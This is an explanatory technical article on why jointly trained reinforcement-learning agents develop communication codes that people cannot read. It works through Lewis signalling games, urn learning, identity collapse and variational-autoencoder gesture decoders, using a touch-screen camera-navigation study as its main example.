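# Communication between jointly trained agents: why it becomes unreadable to people, and how a learned latent space can keep it usable

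## Two learning agents, one channel and one shared reward

Emergent communication is the study of codes that artificial agents develop while they learn to solve a task together. Their signals mean nothing at first, and any meaning they acquire comes from training. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, surveyed this research and gave two motives for it: simulations may shed light on how human language evolved, and agents that can communicate with each other and with people should be more useful. But agents that have learned together often communicate well in a code that people can neither read nor produce, and they can score highly on the task even when this happens. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, divides the field into machine-centred work, which lets artificial languages develop, and human-centred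 work, which has agents use a natural language such as English.

An *agent* here is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. A *reward* is a number that scores the outcome, and *reinforcement learning* methods adjust the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In *joint training*, two or more agents learn at the same time from one shared reward, so each adapts to what the others currently do. The *channel* is whatever carries signals between them, from a list of ten symbols to the path of a finger on a screen.

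The agents learn an *interaction protocol*, a rule that maps one party's signals to what the other party does. Often several protocols would work equally well, and the one in use works only because both parties follow it. Such a protocol is a *convention*, like driving on the left. To build a system for people, designers commonly train an *interface agent*, which interprets signals and acts on them, together with a *user agent*, a learned stand-in for the human. An unreadable protocol causes trouble when a real person replaces the user agent after training.

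### The signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest case in 1969. A sender sees one of N states of the world, called meanings, and sends one of N signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of N acts. Exactly one act is right for each meaning. Both players get a reward of 1 if the receiver picks it and 0 otherwise.

In a perfect code, the sender uses a different signal for each meaning, and the receiver maps each signal back to its meaning. With N meanings and N signals, the sender has N choices for the first meaning and N − 1 for the next, which makes N × (N − 1) × … × 1 = N! perfect codes. That is 6 for three meanings and 3,628,800 for ten. Shearer (2025), in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, compares this with the N^(2N) ways of pairing a fixed sender rule with a fixed receiver rule. For N = 3, 6 of the 729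 pairs are perfect.

All the perfect codes earn the same reward, because the reward depends only on the meaning and the act. We can shuffle the signals in any code, so that the sender now sends signal 2 wherever it used to send signal 1, and so on. If we shuffle the receiver's rule in the same way, every meaning still leads to the same act, so the reward doesn't change. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, concludes that the meaning of the signals is "purely conventional".

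Suppose that people already use one of the six codes for three meanings. The reward is no higher for that code than for the other five. If the agents settle on one of the six at random and a person who knows only the human code replaces the receiver, that person will act correctly one time in three on average. With ten meanings, the average falls to one in ten. Neither rate is better than blind guessing, even though the two agents may still understand each other perfectly.

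### How an early accident settles the code

In the simplest learning models, chance determines which of the N! codes the agents adopt. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) simulated agents that learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each meaning, containing balls labeled with signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing balls labeled with acts. Each urn starts with one ball of each type. In every round, each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and puts it back. If the round succeeds, each player adds another ball of the same type to that urn. If it fails, nothing changes.

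In this example there are three meanings, A, B and C, and three signals. In the first round the meaning is A, the sender draws signal 2, and the receiver draws act A. Each draw had a 1 in 3 chance. Both players add a ball, which raises the chance of each draw to 2 in 4. The table shows how this one association changes under the rule, assuming no other successes have occurred yet.

| Successes so far with "A by signal 2" | Chance that the sender picks signal 2 for A | Chance that the receiver answers signal 2 with act A | Chance that the next success for A again uses signal 2 |
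|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 73% |
| 10 | 85% | 85% | 93% |

The last column rises fastest because a success needs both draws to agree, so the two agents' biases multiply. The accident also affects the other meanings. After ten successes, the receiver answers signal 2 with act B only one time in thirteen, so B will mostly succeed through signals 1 and 3. A few successes elsewhere can still overturn one early success, but early successes have the most influence. Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016) point out in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* that in this kind of learning, later experiences add relatively little to a store that is already large.

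After a million rounds in one of Barrett's successful runs, the sender's urn for meaning A held 333,688 balls for signal 1 and five for the other two signals combined. The sender would draw one of those other signals about once in 67,000 draws, and it would almost certainly fail and earn no ball, so the agents are locked into their code. Other runs locked into other codes, and every permutation occurred.

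Some runs never reached a perfect code. With three meanings, 9.6% of runs ended with a success rate below 0.8, usually because two meanings shared one signal while two signals stood for the third meaning. The failure rate rose to 21.9% with four meanings and 59.4% with eight. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that learning can end, with positive probability, at any of a family of codes that includes imperfect ones.

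Better learning rules can fix the inefficiency, but the choice of code remains just as arbitrary. When Barrett also removed a ball after each failure, the share of four-meaning runs that passed the 0.8 mark rose from 78.1% to 99.2%. Shearer proved that a different urn rule always reaches a perfect code, but different runs often reached different codes. The one regularity was that Shearer's sender, which considers its signals in a fixed order, tended to use the first signal for the most frequent meaning. This preference came from the agent's design, since nothing in the reward favored it.

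Modern agents are neural networks, whose starting biases are messier than a set of equal urns, so the percentages above do not apply to them. The relabelling argument still applies because it concerns only the reward and holds for any learning rule.

### Arbitrary codes, drift and pointless channels

In the simplest case of unreadable communication, agents start from nothing and settle on an arbitrary code. The code may be efficient and stable, but it has no connection with how people already communicate. A person could in principle learn it if someone could write a dictionary.

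*Drift*, by contrast, starts from human language. Designers first train the agents on it, then train them jointly on the task reward. During joint training, the agents' code gradually moves away from what people produce or understand, whether in its grammar, its literal meanings or the way a listener interprets it in context. The signalling game seems at first to rule this out, because if every signal is in use, an agent that departs alone from a perfect code loses reward.

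A real language has unused signals, though, and one is enough to let two agents drift away from the language without losing reward. Suppose the agents use "cat" and "dog" as English speakers do, and also have an unused word, "blick". Because the sender never sends "blick", the receiver's response to it can change without affecting the reward; Skyrms makes the same observation about unsent signals in general. If that response becomes the one for cats, the sender can switch to "blick" for cats without losing reward. "Cat" is then unused, so the receiver's response to it can become the one for dogs, and the sender can start to send "cat" when it sees a dog. After these four changes the pair no longer uses the words as English speakers do, yet the reward has stayed at its maximum throughout. This doesn't prove that agents will drift, or how fast, but it shows that the task reward alone need not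 prevent it.

Jointly trained agents can also settle on a solution that makes the channel pointless. If the channel is wide enough to carry everything the sender observes, the sender can copy its input straight into it and leave the receiver to do the whole task. This is *identity collapse*. For instance, a simulated user of a touch screen might pass along its raw input as a "gesture" that no human hand would make. The reward can be as high as with any sensible protocol. Lazaridou and Baroni note that when agents exchange continuous vectors and the training signal passes back through the channel, the two agents amount to a single large network, and nobody expects the inner layers of a network to be readable. They also report cases where agents conveyed information through the number of turns they took before ending the game instead of through their messages.

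### The variational autoencoder

If the reward cannot favor human signals, the preference for them has to come from elsewhere. Recordings of what people do are an obvious source, and a *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is one way to turn them into a constraint.

An ordinary autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The *encoder* compresses a data point, such as a recorded gesture made up of hundreds of coordinates, into a *code* of a few numbers. The *decoder* turns the code back into a full gesture. Training reduces the *reconstruction error*, which is usually the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that the codes can gather in isolated clusters with large empty regions between them, and that a code from an empty region decodes to meaningless output. This would make the autoencoder unusable for an agent that has to choose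 its own codes.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, changed two things. Their encoder does not return a single point. For each number in the code it returns a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder has to rebuild the data from a random draw around that mean. They also added a penalty for codes that stray from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. In a common form, training minimises

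reconstruction error + β × the sum, over the numbers in the code, of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A mean of 3 with a spread of 1 gives a penalty of 4.5, which discourages distant clusters. A mean of 0 with a spread of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 1.8, which discourages codes from shrinking almost to single points. The codes for different gestures therefore overlap in one region, and the decoder has to produce something sensible across most of it.

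The weight β (1 in the original version) sets the balance between the two terms. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), if the penalty dominates, the code carries almost no information and the reconstructions are blurred; if the penalty is too weak, a code drawn from the Gaussian falls in a region where the decoder has had little training.

### Limits on capacity and limits on form

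A *latent bottleneck* makes an agent act through a decoder trained on human behaviour. The agent's policy picks a code, and the decoder turns that code into the gesture or sentence that the other agent receives. The agent can choose any code, but it can emit only what the decoder can produce.

The guarantee depends on how reliable the decoder is. The decoder can drift too if joint training adjusts it, and its output may not resemble anything human if the policy can pick codes far outside the region that the Gaussian covers.

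The word "bottleneck" also suggests a separate idea, a limit on *capacity*, which is how much information the channel can carry. Three distinct signals carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per message. When Barrett gave agents three meanings and only two signals, every run approached the best possible success rate, two-thirds, but the two signals were still just as arbitrary. A capacity limit can prevent identity collapse, since a sender cannot copy an input that does not fit through the channel, but it does not favor the human code over any other code of the same size.

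A limit on *form* restricts what the signals look like. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (Ueda and Taniguchi, 2023) shows where such a limit enters the training objective. Ueda and Taniguchi treat the sender as an encoder, the message as the code and the receiver as a decoder. In these terms, the usual objective implicitly assumes that all possible messages are equally acceptable in advance. When they replaced this assumption with a learned distribution over messages, in effect a small language model, the messages divided into more meaningful word-like segments. The distribution was learned from the game and not from human text, so the messages became statistically more like language but remained unreadable to people.

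A VAE limits both the capacity of the code and the form of the output, which makes the two limits easy to confuse. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) interprets the β-weighted penalty as a limit on how much the code transmits about the data, so β controls capacity. The form of the output depends on the decoder and the recordings it was trained on.

Even strict limits on the form of messages don't fully solve the relabelling problem. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which Havrylov and Titov used the statistics of English text to constrain their agents' messages. The messages were fluent and grammatical, but nothing tied the words to their English meanings, so the agents' word "dogs" could refer to cats. Ten English words can be paired with ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, so a person could produce all ten words and still not know which to use.

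## Touch-screen navigation: how the gesture can become pointless

Someone who inspects a virtual engine or tours a virtual building on a touch table has to steer a camera with their fingers. The camera has six *degrees of freedom*, meaning six numbers that can change independently, three for its position and three for its orientation. But the fingers only move across a flat surface. Designers normally write the rule that turns two-finger gestures into camera movements by hand. In *Learning 3D Navigation Protocols on Touch Interfaces with Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Debard, Dibangoye and colleagues (2019) tried to have software learn this rule.

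Designers have not agreed on such a rule. *Integrality and Separability of Multi-touch Interaction Techniques in 3D Manipulation Tasks* (Martinet, Casiez and Grisoni, 2012) studies a closely related problem, moving a 3D object. One finger controls two degrees of freedom at best, so two fingers control at most four of the object's six, and the designer has to choose which four. Some techniques let the fingers change position and orientation together, and others separate them. The paper compares two existing techniques with a new one that separates position from orientation completely, and people worked fastest with the new one.

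Watching which gestures people make spontaneously doesn't settle the matter either. Cohé and Hachet (2012), in *Understanding user gestures for manipulating 3D objects from touchscreen inputs*, showed 16 novices short videos of a cube turning, growing or moving, and asked them to draw the gesture that fitted best. The 432 gestures included ten kinds for rotation alone, and the most common made up only 18% of the rotation gestures. Most participants also switched between several strategies.

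Reinforcement learning could in principle search for a good rule, but it typically needs millions of interactions. At one gesture per second, a million gestures would take a person about 278 hours. Recordings can't simply replace the person, because the right gesture depends on what the user wants and on the application's current state (Debard, 2019, *Automatic Learning of Next Generation Human-Computer Interactions*, a doctoral thesis written in partnership with the touch-table maker Itekube). An interface that is still learning will also keep moving the camera to places where nobody has recorded a gesture.

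Debard and colleagues therefore trained a user agent to make the gestures and an interface agent to interpret them. They planned to discard the user agent afterwards and let the interface agent keep learning with real people.

### One step of the task

The task is to line up an arrow attached to the camera with a target arrow that stays still. Leaving out the gesture decoder that Debard and colleagues put between the two agents, one time step runs as follows:

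1. The camera has a pose θₜ, which consists of six numbers.
2. The user agent observes the pose and makes a gesture, gₜ = πᵤ(θₜ). Here πᵤ is the user agent's policy.
3. The interface agent observes the gesture and nothing else. Its policy πᵢ returns a camera movement, Δθₜ = πᵢ(gₜ), which also consists of six numbers.
4. The camera moves to its new pose, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Δθₜ.
5. Both agents receive the same reward, r(Δθₜ, θₜ₊₁).

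In the simplest version, a gesture records the positions of two fingers at two instants. Each position has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so a gesture consists of eight numbers. At every step, the agents receive a penalty equal to the distance between the two arrows, plus a constant 0.2 to encourage speed. They receive a reward of 25 when they finish.

The reward does not include the gesture g, which affects the score only through the camera movement that the interface agent derives from it. Debard and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward is necessary but not sufficient for a good interface, and write that "only humans can assess" its quality.

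They also kept the interface agent from observing the camera or the target, because an agent with that information could steer by itself and would learn to ignore the gestures. The interface agent therefore has to get everything it needs from the gesture, but nothing so far determines how the gesture encodes that information.

### How one agent ends up with the whole task

If we substitute the second step into the third, the camera movement becomes

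Δθ = πᵢ(πᵤ(θ)).

The reward therefore depends only on the *composition* of the two policies, meaning the result of applying one after the other. Suppose F is a steering rule that gives the best camera movement for every pose. Any two policies with πᵢ(πᵤ(θ)) = F(θ) earn the maximum reward, regardless of how much of F each one computes.

One way to divide it is to let the user agent do everything. It works out the camera command F(θ) and writes the six numbers into the gesture, where there is room for eight. The interface agent copies them out again:

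πᵤ(θ) = F(θ) and πᵢ(g) = g.

The opposite division works too. The user agent copies the pose into the gesture, and the interface agent does the steering:

πᵤ(θ) = θ and πᵢ(g) = F(g).

Both are cases of identity collapse. In the second, the interface agent recovers the pose, which Debard and colleagues had withheld from it. It can steer using the pose alone because the user agent has no other information either.

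Plain copying isn't essential. Let h be any invertible function that turns six numbers into a gesture, so that h⁻¹ recovers the original six. The user agent can send h(F(θ)), and the interface agent can apply h⁻¹:

h⁻¹(h(F(θ))) = F(θ).

The camera moves exactly as before. The function h could reverse the order of the numbers, flip some of their signs, or mix them together in a way no person could follow. Reordering six numbers and flipping signs already gives 720 × 64 = 46,080 versions of h, and mixing gives infinitely many more. So the relabelling argument from the signalling game applies to continuous numbers too.

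### Three useless gestures for the same movement

Suppose that the target pose is six zeros, and that the camera stands 4 metres to the right of the target, 2 metres below it and 6 metres behind it, turned by 30 degrees about one axis. Its pose is

θ = (4, −2, 6, 0, 30, 0).

Suppose F is a simple steering rule that halves the remaining error at each step. The command is then (−2, 1, −3, 0, −15, 0), and the new pose is (2, −1, 3, 0, 15, 0).

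Screen coordinates run from 0 to 1, so the agents need to rescale their numbers. They could write each number n as 0.5 + n/100 and fill the coordinates in the order first finger start, first finger end, second finger start, second finger end. They would set the two spare coordinates to 0.5.

| What the user agent writes | First finger | Second finger | What the interface agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
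| The command | (0.48, 0.51) to (0.47, 0.50) | (0.35, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.50) | Reads off the six numbers |
| The pose | (0.54, 0.48) to (0.56, 0.50) | (0.80, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.50) | Reads off the six numbers and multiplies them by −½ |
| The command in reverse order | (0.50, 0.35) to (0.50, 0.47) | (0.51, 0.48) to (0.50, 0.50) | Reads off the six numbers backwards |

All three gestures produce the same camera movement and the same reward. The first two are physically impossible because the second finger would have to pass through the first as it moved across the screen. A hand could perform the third, but a person would have no reason to think of it and would need implausible precision. On a screen 25 centimetres wide, a 2.5-millimetre error in the wrong coordinate would move the camera an extra metre.

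### Why a human protocol can score worse

In the signalling game, the human code earned as much reward as any other perfect code, but here it may earn less. Once two fingers have landed, their movement supplies only four numbers, the limit Martinet and colleagues describe. The other four numbers in the raw gesture are the coordinates of the landing points. People tend to put their fingers down wherever is convenient, but an unconstrained user agent can also use these coordinates to send data.

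Those extra slots matter because no continuous rule can map six independent numbers to four without giving two different commands the same signal. A person might therefore need one gesture to turn the camera and another to move it, while a collapsed pair of agents would do both at once. Each extra step lowers the reward by at least 0.2. Debard and colleagues likewise expected the degenerate solutions to navigate quickly but use gestures that people could not easily make.

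Touch screens can also register more than a human hand can express. Five fingers on a screen supply ten coordinates, but an experiment in *Understanding Hand Degrees of Freedom and Natural Gestures for 3D Interaction* found that the movements of one hand have only four to six degrees of freedom. A communication channel sized to the screen can therefore have more dimensions than its users can control.

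The problem remains with longer gestures. In a second version of the task, each gesture covers ten instants, giving it 40 coordinates, while the interface agent returns nine camera movements, or 54 numbers. The gesture no longer has a coordinate for each of those numbers, but it still has room for the pose, and the interface agent could work out all nine movements from that.

### What the argument proves

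Debard and colleagues write that joint training without a constraint "could naturally lead to degenerate solutions", and a little later that one agent's policy "will degenerate to an identity". The algebra supports only the weaker claim. It shows that collapsed solutions exist and that the reward can't rule them out, but not that learning will reach one.

The paper predicts this collapse but reports no run without the decoder to confirm it. The argument is that copying makes the problem simpler, because one agent has almost nothing to learn and the other faces an ordinary steering task. That seems plausible to a point, but a scrambled code looks at least as likely as a clean copy. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so the user agent's first gestures will already be an arbitrary mixture of the pose values, and nothing in the reward favors untangling it. The difference hardly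 matters to the person who later takes the user agent's place, since neither code resembles anything they would do with their fingers.

### Pinch-to-zoom with a partner that does not learn

Before the 3D task, Debard and colleagues tried a simpler one with a known answer. *Pinch-to-zoom* is the smartphone protocol in which two fingers move, turn and resize a picture. In their version, the user must align a red rectangle on a movable surface with a black rectangle fixed on the screen.

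The protocol has an exact formula, based on the idea that the surface sticks to the fingers. If a finger moves from (x, y) to (x′, y′), then

x′ = a·x − b·y + tₓ

y′ = b·x + a·y + tᵧ

where tₓ and tᵧ shift the surface, and a and b combine its rotation and its change of size. For a rotation by angle α and a scaling by factor σ, a = σ cos α and b = σ sin α. Each finger gives two equations. Two fingers give four, which is just enough to solve for the four unknowns as long as the fingers start at different points.

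For example, suppose one finger slides from (0.4, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.5) and the other from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.5). The gap between them doubles and its direction stays the same, so a = 2 and b = 0. The equations then give tₓ = tᵧ = −0.5. The picture doubles in size around the point halfway between the fingers, as a smartphone user would expect.

In this experiment, Debard and colleagues used a hand-written simulated user with the formula built in, instead of a user agent. At each step, the program calculates the red rectangle's next position on a straight path to the target, with larger movements when it is far away and smaller ones when it is close. It then picks two random points on the rectangle for the fingers to touch and moves them to the positions given by the formula.

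The interface agent received the eight gesture numbers and had to return the four numbers that move the surface. It had no access to the formula or the positions of the rectangles, and its design did not assume that the surface should follow the fingers. Because the touch points were random, it could not succeed by memorizing a few gestures.

After about 300,000 training steps, the agent needed an average of 41 steps per episode over 100 episodes, compared with 40 when the same simulated user was paired with the exact formula. The average rewards were +0.4 and +0.5, respectively. Debard and colleagues had set the reward scale so that a nearly optimal agent would score around zero. They could not tell the learned interface from the exact one by eye. Even this small exercise would have taken a real person more than 80 hours at one gesture per second.

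This outcome fits the earlier algebra, in which the 46,080 scrambled versions and all the others work only if both agents change together. When the user's policy is fixed, a scrambled interface misreads the gestures and loses reward. The interface does best by undoing the user's encoding, which here was the ordinary human one. A partner that behaves like a person and does not learn therefore leads the interface to the human protocol, without any decoder or other limit on the gestures.

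The experiment does not test identity collapse, because collapse requires a user agent that can adapt, and this one could not. It also did not find a previously unknown protocol, since the answer was already built into the simulated user. Debard acknowledges that the handcrafted user forces the agent to learn one specific solution. Unlike a real user, the simulated one always knows the direct path, and its two fingers always indicate exactly the same movement of the surface. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how well the interface would work with a shaky or hesitant hand.

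The method is also hard to extend to the camera. In *Learning Multi-Touch Interfaces*, slides from March 2019, Debard, Wolf and colleagues note that an optimal user can be written down only when the optimal protocol is known, and for 3D navigation there is none. They therefore learned the user as well. This makes both policies adjustable again and brings back the whole family of scrambled solutions, so their user agent had to make its gestures through a decoder trained on recordings of human hands.

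## The gesture decoder: what it restricts and what the experiment showed

The recordings came from Itekube-7, a public collection of 6,591 gestures that 27 people aged 12 to 62 made on a touch table. *Learning to recognize touch gestures* (2018) explains that the participants knew seven classes of gesture and performed each in their own way, anywhere on the screen and at any size, angle or speed. The instructions were minimal so that the data would capture the differences between people. Debard and colleagues took the two-finger gestures from three of the classes (translation, pinch and rotation) and resampled each to ten instants. Each gesture is then a list of 40 coordinates, four for each instant.

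### From 40 coordinates to eight numbers

They trained a VAE to compress each list into a code of eight numbers and rebuild the list from that code. Both halves of the VAE are *recurrent* networks, which process a gesture one instant at a time and keep a memory of earlier instants. The encoder reads the four coordinates of each instant and, after the last one, returns a mean and a spread for each code number. The decoder receives the whole code at every instant and produces the next four coordinates. It can run for fewer or more than ten instants, so the same code can produce a shorter or longer gesture.

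Training minimises

distance between the original and rebuilt gesture + 0.07 × KL divergence from the standard Gaussian.

Debard and colleagues print a minus sign before the second term. This must be a misprint, because they minimise the total, so a minus sign would reward codes that depart from the Gaussian.

The weight of 0.07 makes the penalty fairly mild. A code number with a mean of 3 and a spread of 1 has a penalty of 4.5, which the weight reduces to 0.07 × 4.5 ≈ 0.32. Misplacing all 40 coordinates by 5% of the screen would add about the same amount to the loss, since √(40 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.32. The VAE can therefore spread its codes out somewhat if this makes the rebuilt gestures more accurate.

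The trained VAE was judged by eye. The rebuilt gestures resembled the originals, and some of the code numbers had a recognisable effect. For example, the first controlled pinching and the third controlled clockwise rotation.

### Acting through the decoder

After this training, Debard and colleagues discarded the encoder and placed the decoder, D, between the two agents, with its weights now fixed. The user agent now chooses only a code of eight numbers, z = πᵤ(θ), which the decoder turns into a gesture, D(z). The rest of the step runs as before, so Δθ = πᵢ(D(πᵤ(θ))). The user agent can no longer write its numbers straight into the finger coordinates, as it could in the examples of identity collapse. Gestures in which one finger passes through the other should also disappear, because nobody's hand did that in the recordings.

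### Learning in turns

The agents learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions. Each agent has two networks: an *actor*, which is its policy, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given situation. The agents act for an episode, store every step in a memory, and then train on random batches of 4,096 stored steps. Training moves the critic's estimates closer to the rewards that followed and shifts the actor toward actions with high estimates.

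Training failed when both agents learned at the same time. Debard and colleagues suspect that the value of each action kept changing as the other agent changed. Suppose the user agent sends a code, the interface agent responds to the resulting gesture by turning the camera left, and the reward is good. Later the interface agent may respond to the same gesture by turning the camera right, but the memory still contains the old result.

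They therefore trained the agents in turns. During each epoch, a block of 100 episodes, one agent learned while the other stayed fixed. The interface agent in the pinch-to-zoom experiment also learned from a fixed partner, but that partner was a simulated user designed to follow the human protocol. Here, the first agent to learn adapts to a partner whose weights are still random, and the partner then adapts to the result. Taking turns helps the agents reach a convention, but it doesn't make that convention more likely to be one people would choose.

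The user agent also could not tell how the interface agent would respond to a gesture, a problem a person would recognise. Its actor therefore has a second output that predicts the resulting camera movement, trained on the movements the interface agent actually made. The prediction shares a layer with the policy, so whatever the network learns about the interface can also help it choose codes. The paper reports that this stabilised training. It makes the interface more predictable to the user agent, which has had millions of steps to learn it.

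### What the agents achieved

Debard and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, the decoder produces only two instants at a time and the interface agent returns one camera movement. In the second, which they call *stacking*, the decoder produces a whole gesture of ten instants and the interface agent returns nine movements. They ran each version three times from different random starting points.

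| Version | Steps to reach the target | Reward per episode | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instants | 53 ± 1 | 3.6 ± 1.0 | 17.6 million |
| Ten instants (stacking) | 56 ± 4 | 0.5 ± 1.5 | 24.6 million |
| Theoretical optimum | 40 | 5.0 | – |

The optimum is the number of steps needed if the camera moves as far as the interface allows at each step, whether or not the gestures are natural. The trained agents needed about a third more steps. They learned the task, but even the quicker version needed the equivalent of 204 days of gestures at one per second. In *Co-Adaptation*, a set of slides by one of the paper's authors and a colleague, Canu and Caramiaux (2021) sum up the result in French as "we get there... after 25 million iterations!"

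The two versions took a similar number of steps, given the spread between runs, but the gap in reward is harder to dismiss. At a constant penalty of 0.2 per step, the three extra steps account for only 0.6 of the 3.1 drop in reward. Most of the drop must therefore have come from the other penalty, which means the stacked agents spent more of each episode far from the target.

Even so, the authors prefer the stacked version. They found the two-instant gestures jerky and hard to follow, and write that stacking "makes the protocol usable". They also argue that a run with fewer steps and a higher reward is probably less satisfactory for a user, because it tends to involve harsher changes of movement. They based their preference on watching the agents, looking for finger paths that curve like the camera's path and for similar gestures that lead to similar actions.

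Stacking may also have a practical drawback. The interface agent needs the whole gesture before it can calculate the nine movements, so the camera wouldn't start moving until the person had finished the gesture. A picture on a smartphone follows the fingers as they move, which lets the user correct a mistake halfway through.

### Natural gestures with arbitrary meanings

The decoder determines what a gesture looks like but doesn't affect how the interface agent responds. The table below shows three invented protocols that use only ordinary two-finger gestures.

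| Camera movement | Protocol 1 | Protocol 2 | Protocol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward | Spread the fingers | Turn the fingers clockwise | Pinch the fingers together |
| Roll clockwise | Turn the fingers clockwise | Spread the fingers | Turn the fingers anticlockwise |

All three protocols can earn the same reward if both agents follow the same one. A smartphone user would probably expect the first. Under the second, that user would try to move closer to an engine and end up tilted sideways.

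Many such alternatives exist. Assigning each of the six camera numbers its own code number, in either direction, already allows 20,160 × 64, or about 1.29 million, protocols. They would earn equal rewards only if every code number were about equally clear in the gesture, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But a code number that is easy for a network to read may not be the one a person would use for that movement.

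Even identity collapse remains possible in a less obvious form. Debard and colleagues call the decoder "mandatory" for preventing it. But the user agent could copy the six pose numbers, suitably rescaled, into six of the eight code numbers. The decoder would turn them into a natural-looking gesture. The interface agent would then have to recover the code, which is the job the discarded encoder used to do, and steer from there. If E is the encoder and F is a good steering rule, then

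Δθ = F(E(D(θ))) ≈ F(θ).

This solution is harder to learn than a plain copy because the interface agent has to undo the decoder. The paper does not report how the trained agents divided the work, so it is unknown whether they learned this solution.

Stacking tightens the limit because the same eight code numbers now have to determine nine camera movements, or 54 numbers. The user agent can't specify each movement separately, so the interface agent has to supply the shape of the camera's path. This does restrict what the user agent can specify, but less than the comparison of 8 with 54 suggests. The user agent chooses its code based only on the six pose numbers, and the best path from that pose depends on nothing else, so a code with room for six numbers can still carry everything the task requires.

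Precision is another weak point. The decoder was trained on noisy codes, but in the navigation task it receives exact numbers, apart from any exploration noise from reinforcement learning. The interface agent receives exact coordinates, so it could learn to respond differently to two gestures that differ by a millimetre, a difference too small for a real finger to reproduce reliably. Adding a realistic tremor to the gestures during training would discourage this, but the paper does not mention this step.

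They assume that the code captures "intuitivity and ease of use" because it comes from recordings of people, but the recordings support only part of that assumption. The participants had no camera to steer and performed a pinch because they knew it was one of the classes. The data therefore show how people pinch, but not what they expect a pinch to do in a virtual building. Cohé and Hachet's drawing study suggests that these expectations vary a good deal.

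### The tests that are missing

Debard and colleagues report no human test of the navigation interface and no measure of how intuitive it is. They also report no run without the decoder, which would show whether unconstrained agents collapse and how much the decoder reduces speed. The theoretical optimum of 40 steps can't replace that run, because two ordinary learning agents might fall short of it for reasons unrelated to natural gestures.

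Researchers could run an inexpensive first test with people by repeating Cohé and Hachet's drawing study with camera movements and counting how often people choose the gesture that the learned interface uses for each movement. This would test the meaning of the gestures directly, before anyone had to practise with the interface.

The follow-ups do not include such a test. The paper on the navigation experiment described fine-tuning with real users as the main remaining problem, and Debard's thesis lists more human-like user models and adaptation during real use as future work. *Quentin Debard*, a publication list from LIRIS, the Lyon laboratory where Debard did the research, contains nothing later than the thesis. The 2021 slides by Canu and Caramiaux present the navigation experiment again without user evaluation, although a sound-design project in the same slides included a workshop with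 professional designers. Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) later trained a user agent and an interface agent together for adaptive menus.

### How far a code can stray

Even human-looking gestures are guaranteed only for codes from the region where the decoder was trained. *LASER* (2026), a paper on learning from fixed datasets, enforces this condition by restricting the agent to codes that the training distribution could plausibly have produced.

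Designers therefore need to limit the agent's choice of code. Several systems do this with some version of the formula

z = μ + λσ · tanh(a).

Here a is the raw output of the policy, and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. μ is the centre of the permitted range, σ is its natural scale, and λ is a factor the designer chooses. Debard and colleagues mention the tanh only as a detail of the user agent's network. In effect, the tanh sets μ = 0, σ = 1 and λ = 1, which keeps every code number between −1 and 1.

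That is a cautious limit. A random draw from an eight-number Gaussian lies about 2.7 from the centre on average, and the most distant permitted code lies at √8 ≈ 2.8, so the user agent can't choose codes far from the centre, where random draws are rare. The limit also rules out many ordinary codes, since only about 5% of random draws have all eight numbers between −1 and 1. It probably excludes some human gestures along with the strange ones.

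A tanh does not prevent codes inside the permitted region from decoding into bad gestures. The paper examines rebuilt gestures and the effect of changing one code number at a time, but the user agent can change all eight at once, in combinations that no recording produced.

### Evidence from animated characters and robots

Researchers in animation and robotics have tested the same idea more thoroughly. Their policies steer a human or animal figure by choosing codes for a decoder trained on recorded motion. These experiments deal only with how the movement looks, because no second agent has to interpret it.

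*Character Controllers Using Motion VAEs* (Ling, Zinno and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest match, a system trained on 17 minutes of recorded walking, running and turning. Its decoder takes the character's current pose and a code of 32 numbers, and returns the next pose. As in the gesture experiment, the researchers discarded the encoder, kept the decoder fixed and trained a policy to choose the codes. The policy learned to run to a target, respond to a joystick, follow a path and explore a maze.

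They measured *foot skating*, the distance a foot slides while it should be planted. The original recordings averaged 0.10 centimetres per frame. With random codes, their main model averaged 0.067. When trained policies chose the codes for the same decoder, the average rose to between 0.24 and 0.30, depending on the task. Two other versions of the model showed the same pattern, and in every task the trained policies produced more skating than the recordings.

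The decoder was the same in both conditions, so the policies' choices must account for the difference. Some of it may come from the tasks, which require sharp turns that a random walk seldom includes. The policies also had much more freedom than the gesture agent. Ling and colleagues used λ = 4 because it covers most of the Gaussian, but that range also includes a large region where random draws almost never fall. A typical random draw of 32 numbers lies about 5.6 from the centre, while the furthest corner of the permitted range is at 22.6. They did not test how often the policies used such remote codes, or whether a tighter limit would have reduced the skating.

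They also observed that the trained policies often favoured right turns, even though the recordings contained a mirror image of every movement and so had as many left turns as right. They suggest that a policy happens to learn a good right turn first, uses it more often, and so gets less practice with left turns. Early accidents determined the conventions in Barrett's urns in much the same way. A decoder can't prevent this, because left and right turns look equally human.

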